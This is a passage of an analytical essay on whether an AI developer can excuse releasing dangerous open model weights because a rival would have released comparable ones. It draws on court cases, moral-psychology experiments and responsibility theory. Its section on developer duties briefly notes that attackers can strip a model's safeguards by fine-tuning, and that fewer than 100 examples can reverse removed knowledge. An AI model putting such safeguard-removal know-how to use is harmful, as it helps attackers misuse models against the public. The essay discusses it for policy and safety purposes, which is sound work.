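A court came closest to the bare moral question in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. In July 1995, he helped to shoot hundreds of unarmed Muslim men at a farm near Srebrenica. He thought he had killed about 70. He said he had refused at first, and that his commander had told him he could line up with the victims and be shot too. Refusing would have saved nobody, because the rest of the squad would have carried on.

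Erdemović pleaded guilty before the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 1997 its appeal judges ruled, by three votes to two, that duress could not be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, though it could reduce his sentence. Two judges in the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, refused to make the answer depend on weighing the lives at stake. They wanted a clear rule that would protect civilians in war. At a new sentencing hearing the following year, Erdemović received five years instead of ten.

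Antonio Cassese, who dissented, thought the law contained no such absolute rule. He would have allowed the defence, but only if the soldier faced an immediate threat to life or limb, had no other way out, had not put himself in that situation, and did no more harm than he avoided. Someone who kills an innocent person to save himself will almost never meet the last condition. But Cassese thought he might if the victims were certain to die whatever he did, since refusing would then save no one and add his own death to theirs.

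In Cassese's opinion, replacement matters because it changes the comparison between the harm done and the harm avoided, but only for someone threatened with death. If the same soldier had volunteered because the pay was good, he would have had no defence under Cassese's conditions, even though his comrades would have shot the prisoners without him. A faced commercial pressure and could have withheld the weights without anyone coming to harm. Even the judge who took replacement most seriously therefore offers A nothing except perhaps a smaller penalty.

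The majority acknowledged that its view would require a soldier to die even when his death would benefit no one. The Solzhenitsyn principle would require the same. The judges could make the rule less harsh by reducing the sentence, and a critic might say that they agreed with Cassese about blame and disagreed only about the verdict.

### Coal and oil

Fossil fuel companies have made the replacement excuse more openly than any of these defendants. They call it market substitution and argue that if they don't mine the coal, someone else will sell coal to the same customers.

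Gloucester Resources wanted to open a coal mine in New South Wales, and went to court when it was refused permission. It argued that the mine would not increase emissions because steelmakers would otherwise get the coal elsewhere. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, rejected this argument. He found that the company hadn't shown that another mine would replace this one, and that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical alternative might have the same impact. Apart from climate, he also objected to the mine's effects on the landscape and the town.

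Preston's first reason could fail in the next case if a company brought better evidence, but the second would apply even if the evidence were perfect. The second reason amounts to a version of the view that A has to justify its own release, not B's.

The Hague Court of Appeal gave substitution much more weight in *Milieudefensie v. Shell* (2024). In 2021 a lower court had ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Shell had argued that competitors would take its place, but the lower court answered that this could not excuse the company and that every reduction helps. The appeal court agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but cancelled the order. It reasoned that Shell could meet the target for its customers' emissions by no longer reselling fuel bought from other producers. Other traders would then sell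 the same fuel to the same customers, and emissions would not fall. The environmental group Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

The two courts reached different results, but both ruled against the side that failed to prove its prediction. In Australia, a company wanted permission to do something harmful and had to support its claim that other suppliers would take its place. In the Netherlands, campaigners wanted an order and had to show that it would work.

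The Dutch court was also talking about resale. It said separately that oil companies should consider how new supplies could slow the move to cleaner energy. It added that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with this, though the case wasn't about those investments. A similar distinction applies to model weights. A website that stops hosting B's model achieves little if a dozen others have copies. A developer that withholds a new model is more like a company that leaves its oil in the ground, and whether anyone replaces that model depends on whether a rival has an equally good one to publish.

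### When replacement counts

| Case | What might have happened anyway | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Anderson* | Another fire would have burned the property | None on liability |
| Draft Restatement on remedies | An innocent event later causes the same loss | Ends the damages at that point |
| *Burrage* | Other drugs might have killed Banka | Removed the 20-year minimum but not the conviction for selling heroin |
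| Van Anraat | Iraq had other suppliers until 1984 | None on guilt, and their withdrawal counted against him |
| Kouwenhoven | Taylor may have had other sources of weapons | The court ignored it |
| *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* | The wrongdoers might have used other companies | The Court ruled for the companies for other reasons |
| Erdemović | Other soldiers would have shot the victims | No defence, though the dissent would have allowed one under duress |
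| *Gloucester* | Another mine would supply the coal | Rejected as unproven and as beside the point |
| *Shell* | Other traders would sell the fuel | Helped to defeat the order |

The claim that others would have supplied the same thing is strongest when a court is deciding whether to prevent something. Whatever we think of the company, an order that changes nothing is pointless, as the court said in *Shell*. The claim also works when a statute makes it part of the offence that the defendant's act made a difference to the outcome, as in *Burrage*. When a court is deciding who contributed to a past harm, the claim usually counts for little, and later events affect only the damages.

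If B's weights were already public and just as good, that pattern would give A a reasonable defence against a government that wanted to ban its release, but a poor one against the families.

This gives the contribution view only limited support, because judges have practical reasons to rely on what happened rather than on what might have happened. They can examine the ashes or the attacker's computer, while a defendant can easily invent an account of his rivals' plans. They also know that if two wrongdoers could each escape liability by pointing to the other, victims would go uncompensated and nobody would have a reason to be careful. Someone who thinks that A did no harm could accept these as good reasons for courts to ignore the excuse and still believe that the excuse is true.

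### The law on open weights

As of October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether developers can excuse releasing open weights by arguing that others would have released comparable ones. One statute, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, touches on this argument. The act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Its definition of those risks excludes information a model provides if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like A's or B's).

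A could therefore leave out the danger that its model repeats information in a public textbook, but not the danger that it repeats information that B's model would provide. The legislature chose nearly the same baseline as the second version of Meta's framework. The Act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Like Meta's "material factor", that test doesn't seem to depend on whether B's model could have done the same.

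The Act mostly covers disclosure and doesn't specify whether A would owe the families anything. A court deciding this would probably start from the older cases, and A's lawyers would have to persuade it that B's weights were more like the innocent event that ends the damages than like the second fire.

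## How people judge and use the excuse

If the families' case reached a jury, A would have to persuade ordinary people that B's weights count in its favour. Psychologists have studied how responsible people hold someone who was easy to replace, while economists have studied whether people behave worse when they expect others to do the same harm without them. The answers can differ because people sometimes act on an excuse they don't accept. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Andrew Fastow, who went to prison after helping to hide huge losses at the energy company Enron. He said that if he had refused, Enron would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it".

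### How observers judge someone who was easy to replace

Wu and Gerstenberg asked people about a village where building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. The villagers who helped always contributed equally and finished the ship, but the number of other carpenters, blacksmiths and tailors who could have helped instead varied. Participants rated each builder's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100.

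Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that the ratings would fall as the chance of finding a substitute rose. If substitute *i* would have been free with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that at least one of *n* substitutes would have stepped in is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If three substitutes are each free a quarter of the time, there is a 58% chance that at least one is free to step in. If each is free three quarters of the time, the chance is 98%.

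Wu and Gerstenberg ran three online experiments with 100 participants each. The participants in the third were Stanford undergraduates, who judged two contributors at a time instead of three. In each experiment, half the participants judged builders, and the other half judged gears in a machine that worked the same way. The table shows ratings for builders, calculated from the average effects estimated in the study. The ratings for the third experiment are for a builder who was usually busy.

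| What varied | Rating if nobody could have replaced the builder | Rating if somebody certainly would have | Participants who seemed to judge by contribution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of substitutes | 88 | 60 | 18 of 50 |
| Number of substitutes and how busy they were | 77 | 64 | 17 of 50 |
| The same, and how busy the builder was | 75 | 59 | 10 of 50 |

Even when a replacement was certain, the rating fell by only a sixth to a third. If jurors judged A the same way, B's weights would reduce A's responsibility but leave most of it. The first substitute lowered the rating the most, and each additional one had a smaller effect. A would therefore gain more from showing that one rival had comparable weights than from showing that a tenth did.

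A builder with four substitutes who were mostly free got an average rating of 63, against about 70 when the four were mostly busy. So participants' judgements followed the chance that someone would have stepped in, not just the number of substitutes. In this village, that was also the chance that the ship would have been finished anyway, because any available substitute would have done the job. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether people care about how easily someone could be replaced or about whether the outcome would have changed. To separate the two, participants would have to judge builders whose substitutes were easy to find but bad at the work. A developer whose rival had published a weaker model would be in that position.

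In the third experiment, Wu and Gerstenberg also tested a rival theory that people are more responsible the easier it is to imagine them acting differently. It implies that a killer who never wavers is less responsible than one who hesitates. The participants didn't judge this way. They gave slightly higher ratings to builders who had been likely to help from the start, although this difference, unlike the one for gears, could have been chance. So A probably can't expect leniency for having always been determined to publish.

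A sizeable minority ignored substitutes. One participant wrote that all three builders shared equally in the success "regardless of how many people were available". This is close to the view that contributing to an outcome is enough to make someone responsible for it, and a jury judging A might well include people who hold that view.

The main weakness of these experiments is that nothing bad happens in them. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame in the same way, but they didn't test this, and they note that people tend to blame more strongly than they praise. Participants also seem to have been judging causal responsibility rather than fault, because they rated the gears much as they rated people, and nobody thinks a gear is at fault. A jury judging A would also want to know what A knew and why it published.

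### Mice and markets

Wu and Gerstenberg support their prediction about blame partly with experiments that the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in 2013. But those experiments measured what people were willing to do, not how they judged others.

Falk and Szech offered people a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Of 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46.0%) took the money. Others entered a market in which a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72.2%) were willing to accept €10 or less in at least one of ten rounds. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been gassed, so each refusal saved one, though participants learned this only afterwards.

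In the University of Bonn's 2013 press release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values*, Falk says that traders in markets with many buyers and sellers can tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." Szech adds that markets hardly changed people's choices about morally neutral goods, because those choices need no excuse.

However, the excuse can't explain the result in the two-person market, because a seller who refused there had no competitor to take her place, so her mouse lived. Falk and Szech also ran a larger market, where prices fell as well. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, point out that prices can fall without people becoming less moral.

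*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) offers another explanation of the two-person result, which is that traders chose ten times while people who decided alone chose once. The experimenters varied the market and repetition independently to separate their effects. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India. The table shows how many would give up the donation for ten francs or less.

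| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two-person market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no significant difference, but repetition did. Part of the increase comes from how both teams counted. They used the lowest price a person accepted in any round, and ten rounds give people more chances to accept a low one. Using each person's median price instead lowers the ten-round figures to 57.1% without a market and 56.6% with one, which are still higher than the one-round figures.

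Bartling and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the market caused the change in people's behaviour in the two-person experiment. But they didn't test the replacement excuse either, because each of their traders could also save the donation by refusing. Testing the excuse's effect requires experiments in which refusing might achieve nothing.

### Groups in which one person is enough

Falk, Neuber and Szech put people in groups of eight, each with eight mice. Everyone chose at the same time whether to take €10, and if even one person took it, all eight mice died. This matches the position of A and B in "Both used", where either release alone was enough for the attack. Each person made this choice only once, so repetition can't explain the result.

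In the groups, 58.6% of 128 people took the money, compared with 46.0% of 124 who each decided alone about one mouse. The difference is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The people who decided alone may be the same 124 as in the 2013 study, since the numbers match exactly. If so, the two studies aren't fully independent evidence.

People who thought the other seven might all refuse were much less likely to take the money. Of those who were certain that refusing would be useless, 17.9% refused anyway, as someone who held the Solzhenitsyn principle would.

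Every group lost all its mice, in large part because of the rule. If people in groups had taken the money at the 46% rate, fewer than 1% of groups would have spared their mice. A better comparison is with what people would do if they alone decided the fate of eight mice. Falk and colleagues estimate from the choices and expectations in the groups that only 8.9% would take the money. At that rate, nearly half the groups would have saved their mice. The estimate relies on assumptions about how people's reluctance to kill varies, so it is less certain than the raw percentages.

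This effect is related to diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible because others could act too. In the best-known example, each witness to an emergency feels less responsible for helping when there are more witnesses. But any witness who helps will succeed, so she can't truthfully say that helping would be useless. By contrast, someone who turns down €10 in one of these groups, or a developer that withholds its weights, may achieve nothing.

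Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer in place of each mouse. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves, compared with 58.3% in groups. When they faced the same choice again, the share rose another 12.5 percentage points in groups but barely changed among people deciding alone.

In another version, the eight members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. About 32% took the money when nobody before them had, compared with about 95% once somebody had. The people who chose first took it 43.3% of the time, about as often as people deciding alone. After seeing the donation lost in the first round, 76.7% of them took the money in the second.

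That seems to suggest that developers will behave worse once a rival has published. But the donation case differs from "Already public" in a way that matters to anyone who thinks contributing to a harm is enough to be responsible for it. Once somebody has destroyed the donation, the next person to take €10 contributes nothing to its loss. In "Already public", A's weights did the damage, even though B's could have done it.

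On average, people greatly overestimated the chance that everyone else in the group would refuse, and outside observers who were paid for accurate guesses made about the same mistake. So people didn't seem to be convincing themselves that someone else would do it just to feel better. A company with a launch date and investors might be more inclined to believe that its rivals would release comparable weights.

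### A market where others really do step in

Ziegler and colleagues tested replacement more directly. Traders could make small profits, but each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market each trader could exchange only one unit, and in another only three, so a trader who held back could reduce the total number of trades. In a third, any trader could supply the whole market, so others could make every trade she refused. This third market is the closest of these experiments to A's case, since one developer's weights can serve every attacker.

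Ziegler and colleagues then looked at trades that earned almost nothing and did comparatively great harm. In the market where others could fully replace a trader, 83% of participants tried to make such trades, compared with 16% where each could trade one unit and 32% where each could trade three.

Most participants in the unrestricted market traded, although a few unscrupulous traders could have produced a lot of trade by themselves. To test whether such traders explained the harm, Ziegler and colleagues ran a version in which everyone knew that the other traders had fairly average morals, and the harm was just as great. They also told some participants how active traders had been in earlier sessions. Those who came to expect more of the others to trade also traded more themselves. This is good evidence that expecting to be replaced caused people to trade more, because the experimenters had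 changed that expectation.

The participants thought people would find trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, yet they traded much more in the unrestricted one. So the excuse can change what people do without changing what they think is right.

It may also make them too cynical. According to an abstract of an earlier version of the paper, on the University of Bologna's website, people underestimated how moral others were after trading, and some of the bad behaviour continued outside the market. A developer that has watched its rivals publish weights for years might likewise underestimate how willing they are to stop.

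### Whether a social norm limits the excuse

A clear rule against doing something wrong might make people less willing to excuse it on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, found that people didn't use this excuse when there was a social norm that the selfish act was immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else would have done so.

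In the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say more cautiously that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect. This caution seems right, because a norm may discourage people from using the excuse but doesn't reliably stop them. Most participants in the vaccine experiment traded even though they knew they were breaking a norm, and Falk and colleagues' mouse and charity experiments also involved choices that most people would find at least uncomfortable.

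The excuse could also weaken the norm against releasing dangerous weights. In a study of consumers, Danzer and Holzmann found that replacement excuses affected people's beliefs about how common selfish behaviour was and how acceptable others found it. The excuses also made selfish choices feel less wrong. If the same happens among developers, each release defended by pointing to a rival could make the next one seem more normal.

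No clear norm exists against open weights, since hundreds of organisations signed the open letter in their favour. A norm against publishing models that have failed particular safety tests would be easier to agree on, and a developer that broke it would find it harder to claim that everyone does the same.

### What happens when many developers use it

Suppose eight developers independently decide whether to publish a dangerous model, and one release is enough to make it available to attackers. The table uses invented figures to show what happens if the excuse makes each developer somewhat more likely to publish.

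| Chance that each developer publishes | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| 2% without the excuse, 4% with it | Rises from 15% to 28% |
| 10% without the excuse, 20% with it | Rises from 57% to 83% |
| 50% without the excuse, 60% with it | Rises from 99.6% to 99.9% |

The excuse does the most damage when developers would otherwise be fairly restrained. If half of them would publish anyway, it hardly matters whether the rest accept the excuse. The calculation leaves out any influence developers have on each other, for which there is little direct evidence.

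The experiments support a practical worry like Glover's, that people with something to gain will misuse the excuse if others accept it too readily. They don't show that the excuse is invalid. Once B has published, A can truthfully say that B's weights are available, however badly B justified the decision. Nor can experiments settle the philosophical problem that two developers could each excuse themselves by citing the other.

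It is unclear how far the experiments apply to real developers. The economists mostly studied students who had about €10 at stake. An AI company may have billions of dollars at stake, which could make the excuse more tempting, but it also has lawyers and safety staff, and a reputation to lose. Falk and colleagues paid participants in the mouse experiment in sealed envelopes so that nobody would know what each had chosen, whereas A's name would be on its release. A company can also spend weeks finding out whether a comparable model exists, while a student decides in a few minutes.

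None of these experiments involved AI developers. The nearest evidence is a 2022 study in which David Widder and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source deepfake project. The contributors' belief that the technology was inevitable helped shape what they felt responsible for. So did the open-source principle that anyone may use the code for any purpose. The study predates today's powerful open-weight models, and interviews can't show whether the contributors would have stopped if they had thought nobody else would build such tools.

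The same difficulty arises when powerful people use the excuse in public. In 2016 the British minister Boris Johnson told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would happily take its place, and with fewer scruples. He may have been sincere and correct, but we can't tell whether this was why the government kept selling. For A, the best evidence would be records from before the release. If A's staff stopped arguing against release when they heard about B's weights, the excuse probably affected the decision. If nobody mentioned B until after the attack, the excuse didn't affect it.

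## How much responsibility is left, and what it requires

Even if A bears some responsibility for the patients' deaths, it could argue that it bears less because B published too. A could argue that if two developers release comparable weights, each should carry half the responsibility, and if ten do, each should carry a tenth.

This treats responsibility as a pie of fixed size, so that each slice shrinks as more people become responsible. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that this is a mistake, which philosophers now call the pie fallacy. On his view, how responsible someone is for an outcome depends on facts about her, the outcome and the connection between them, and not on how responsible anyone else is.

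An assassin who shoots a man dead does the same thing whether or not a second assassin's equally deadly bullet hits him at the same moment. It would be strange if she were only half as responsible because a stranger also fired. "Both used" is similar, since either model was enough for the attack. If Zimmerman is right, A and B are each as responsible as they would have been if the other had never existed.

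### When the attacker needed both models

A philosopher who recently revisited Zimmerman's argument agrees with him about the two assassins but not about a tougher victim, whom only two bullets could kill. In that case each shot only partly caused the death, so each assassin is less responsible than one who killed the man alone. Likewise, if A's model could only find the hospital's flaw and B's could only exploit it, A supplied just part of the help the attacker needed.

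Zimmerman thought this made no difference. Even a single deadly bullet kills only if other conditions hold, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and he regarded the second shot as one more such condition. The reply is that when we assign responsibility, we normally treat the missing vest as background and the second shot as a cause. That seems right, but it doesn't show that responsibility is divided among people like a pie. The first assassin's responsibility would be reduced just as much if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and fired by accident, even though nobody else would then bear the rest.

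Dividing responsibility by contribution has an awkward result, though. A is less responsible when the attacker needed both models, and A could have saved the patients by withholding its own, than when either model was enough and A could not have saved them. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that reverses this. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act. If either model was enough, B's weights would have to be unavailable before the deaths depended on A, so *N* is 1 and A's responsibility is one half.

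The table compares A's responsibility with what it would have been if A had been the only developer.

| What happened | Equal shares | Chockler and Halpern | Zimmerman | By contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker used A's weights, and B's were available | Half | Half | All | All |
| He used both, and either was enough | Half | Half | All | All |
| He used both, and needed both | Half | All | All | Part |

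With ten interchangeable models, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives A a degree of responsibility of one tenth, the same number as dividing responsibility equally among the ten. This is why their critic accuses them of the pie fallacy. But they could answer that they are measuring how far the deaths were from depending on A, which is a fact about A's connection to the deaths.

So Zimmerman's argument defeats only one version of A's plea, "B is to blame too, so I am less to blame". A can still say "the deaths didn't depend on me, so I am less to blame", which is roughly why Lepora and Goodin reduce the blame of a helper whose contribution wasn't central. We can tell which plea a developer is making by imagining that the rival is replaced with something nobody is responsible for, such as a very old textbook that would have helped the attacker equally well. If the plea would then fail, it was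 about sharing blame.

The attacker's guilt doesn't reduce A's responsibility either. Suppose somebody lights the fuse of a bomb, the fuse goes out, and a passer-by relights it. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if the fuse had burned down by itself. This seems to be because lighting the fuse wasn't enough to kill anyone. The reason can't be that the passer-by took some of her blame, since she would seem no more responsible if lightning had relit the fuse. In the same way, A's release wasn't enough to kill the patients, which limits A's responsibility whether or not B published.

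### Blame and repair

Compensation, unlike responsibility, has a fixed total. If the families lost $12 million and developers A and B each paid the full amount, the families would receive twice what they lost. A and B can therefore each be fully responsible for the deaths and still have to divide the $12 million between them.

Barry and Øverland propose that the people whose conduct actually brought about the harm should be the first to owe compensation. If Tom had shovelled his waste into the lake only after Robinson drowned, Robinson's relatives would have a claim against the earlier shovellers but not against Tom. In "Already public", A would therefore owe compensation and B wouldn't, because the attacker never used B's weights. In "Months later", B owes nothing for an attack that happened before it published. In "Both used", both owe compensation. Barry and Øverland leave open whether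 people whose conduct didn't bring about the harm also owe something, so B could still owe a lesser amount.

Sometimes nobody can find out who caused the harm. Everyone who took part should then pay an equal share, except that those who were more likely to have contributed or were more culpable should pay more. Some people may therefore pay for a harm they had no part in. Barry and Øverland think this is fair because each participant wrongly risked contributing to Robinson's death, and so has no right to the benefit of the doubt.

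They also think that Tom should share what he gained by shovelling, even if his chance of contributing was very low. If his waste did help to drown Robinson, he has no claim to any of the gains and also owes compensation. For A, this could mean giving up the revenue from the release, which might be much more than the families lost.

If this is extended to A, which only enabled the harm, the attacker should pay first, although he probably does not have $12 million. The extension also applies only if A's release was wrongful or infringed the patients' claims. If the excuse succeeds in its strongest form, so that A did no harm, the families have no claim of this kind against A. They might still ask it for help, as they might ask anyone who could easily afford it.

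### Dividing the bill by market share

American courts have another way to help victims who can't identify the company that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell said that DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage, had given her a tumour years later. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't tell which one had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would be liable for damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills.

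This suits the drug well because the pills were alike, so a company's share of sales was a reasonable guide to its share of the injuries. Over thousands of cases, each company would pay for roughly as much harm as it caused.

Model weights are free to download and aren't alike. Suppose investigators can't tell whose weights the attacker used, A's model has three million downloads and B's has one million, but each of B's downloads is five times as likely to end in an attack because B's model is better at hacking. The families' $12 million could be divided in several ways:

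| Rule | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $6 million | $6 million |
| Share of downloads | $9 million | $3 million |
| Chance that the attacker used each model | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |

The last rule is closest to Barry and Øverland's, which would charge more to those more likely to have contributed. Downloads are easier to count but can mislead, because one person may download the same files many times and another may pass on uncounted copies. A court could use downloads as a starting point and let each developer show that its model was less useful for the attack.

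Market share was attractive for DES because errors averaged out over many cases, which can't happen with a single attack. If the attacker used only one model, one developer pays for an attack it had no part in and the other pays too little. And if each developer owes only its own share, the families lose B's share whenever B is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Market share would work better for a fund that compensates the victims of many attacks, with developers paying in according to how often investigators find their models on attackers' computers.

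### Checking the rival's weights and testing one's own

Suppose the excuse fully succeeds because B's weights were just as good and the patients would have died whatever A did. A still had a duty to find this out before publishing, and it could still be responsible for harm from the next attack.

Every position that gives the excuse any weight supports a duty to check that B's weights are comparable. Without that check, A would be reckless even on the counterfactual account. A single test isn't enough. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a biology test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 scored about the same. A developer that ran only this test could have sincerely made the excuse, but gpt-oss clearly beat its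 open rivals on OpenAI's newer troubleshooting test, which would have undermined it.

A should also test its model after deliberately trying to make it dangerous. Lepora and Goodin's "should have known" standard supports this, because hostile modification is an obvious thing for an attacker to try. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. They note that a skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download. So it isn't enough to test what an unskilled attacker could do alone.

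Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations, and found such tests only for gpt-oss. Others may have run tests without reporting them. A reassuring result is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the outcome can depend heavily on the attacker's training data and settings, and nobody can try every combination. The tests protect people only if a bad result can stop the release, because testing doesn't make the weights any safer.

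### Filtering the training data

If A removes dangerous material before training, stripping out the model's refusals won't give an attacker knowledge that the model never learned. The contribution view supports this filtering because it lowers the chance that A's weights will be part of an attack. The counterfactual account supports it less when the excuse is true, because the attacker can use B's unfiltered weights instead. But filtering would still matter if B's model turned out to be less comparable than A thought.

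The best evidence is about biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the main training set. They then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from scientific papers covering the missing biology. After 10,000 steps of this training, far more than earlier defences had withstood, the models still did poorly on questions about that material. Filtering did not visibly harm their other abilities.

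The filtered models could still answer the questions when given a passage containing the answer. Another defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that somebody who can find the passage can also read it without a model. But nobody has yet tested whether a large model that lacks the background knowledge is much worse at finding and using such material.

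These were small models, and the questions tested knowledge related to biological weapons rather than the ability to make one. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a serious attacker could easily use more computation. Results for larger models are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, perhaps because of how OpenAI did it.

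Removing dangerous knowledge after training is a poor substitute. Fewer than 100 training examples can reverse the removal, according to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

There is little evidence that filtering would help prevent the attack on the hospital. The skills used to break into a network overlap with those used to write and repair software, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate them. A could therefore have a duty to filter out virology but no reliable way to build a good programming model that is bad at hacking.

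### Staging access

Glover's reminder to consider the alternatives supports giving trusted users the model first. Arguments from Pinkert and Björnsson support this too, because delaying the wider release gives rivals a chance to respond. It can also give defenders time to fix flaws, as Z.ai's partners may have done during the GLM-5.3 delay.

No study shows how many attacks staging prevents. Casper and colleagues surveyed ten developers, and none mentioned staging in their documentation. The restrictions end once the weights are public, so the benefit has to come from what the developer and its partners learn or fix beforehand. If A sets the publication date in advance and will release the weights regardless of what the partners find, staging only delays the release.

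Developers could also keep part of the model on their own servers while users run the rest. This would let A watch for misuse during the trial, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small. Splitting the model also slows it down.

### Paying for defences

If A's excuse is true, withholding the weights would not have saved the patients, but repairing the hospital's software might have, because a repair works whichever model the attacker uses. Someone who judges by consequences therefore has a stronger reason to make A pay for defences than to make it filter its data. Barry and Øverland's view that Tom should share his gains suggests that the money could come from A's gains.

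In the earlier example, the chance of an attack was 10% if A published its weights and 9% if only B did. If A paid for defences that cut the risk by a fifth, the chance would be 8% with A's release, lower than the 9% if A withheld its weights and paid nothing. But A could also withhold the weights and pay for the defences, which would lower the chance to 7.2%. Paying for defences doesn't justify the release unless A couldn't or wouldn't have paid for them without releasing the weights.

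Tse and colleagues give examples such as better network security and checks by companies that make DNA to order. They also say that open weights can help defenders, but lower the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain access to new abilities. We don't know how much protection each dollar buys. Defenders' work with Mythos Preview showed that early access can help them find many flaws, but not how many attacks this prevented.

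### Publishing the reasoning

Before release, A should say in writing which rival models it compared with its own, what it tested and what result would have stopped the release. Gardner's view supports this because people can justify themselves only by reasons they actually had, and a dated document is good evidence of those reasons. Pinkert would also want A to say whether it would hold back if its rivals did.

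Developers currently leave a lot out when they describe their safeguards. Six of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' survey mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in no more than a sentence or two. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who said they filtered their data did not explain precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. Outsiders can't assess a safeguard described that briefly. A can publish the scores and still leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the exact training recipe that made its model dangerous.

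Publishing the reasoning helps other people find mistakes in it and makes it harder for A to invent reasons after the attack, but it doesn't make the weights harder to misuse.

A still has things to do once the weights are out. It can look for modified copies on public websites, ask the hosts to remove dangerous ones, and warn hospitals about new methods of attack. It can also study misuse of similar models that companies run on their own servers. Hidden marks in the weights could help investigators trace a copy, but current marks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compressing the model or training it further, and a determined attacker would probably remove them.

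### Publishing first and publishing later

The first developer to publish has the weakest excuse and the most to gain from caution. No comparable weights exist yet, so it can only predict that somebody will release them. Suppose A publishes in January and B in May. A can't excuse an attack in March by pointing to B's weights, even if they turn out to be identical to its own. In the case "B follows A", B's weights wouldn't excuse an attack in June either.

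Staged access and filtering also achieve the most when a developer is first, because attackers can't get the same abilities elsewhere. A developer that publishes after a rival can download and test the rival's weights, so it has little excuse for guessing what they can do. Holding back may then achieve almost nothing, but the developer can still pay for defences and must withhold any ability that the rival's model lacks.

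Publishing later doesn't necessarily make a developer less liable for compensation. In the lake example, the order of shovelling decides who pays, because the first 40 loads drown Robinson and the later ones add nothing. With model weights, who pays depends on whose weights the attacker uses. If B publishes first but the attacker uses only A's weights, A pays first under Barry and Øverland's rule, even though B made such attacks possible for everybody. B would share the cost of compensation if its release had led A to publish, because it would then have contributed to the attack through A.

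A developer can also be the first to publish one capability and a later publisher of others. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, most of its customers could already get comparable weights elsewhere, but no comparable weights were available to people who wanted to build browser exploits.
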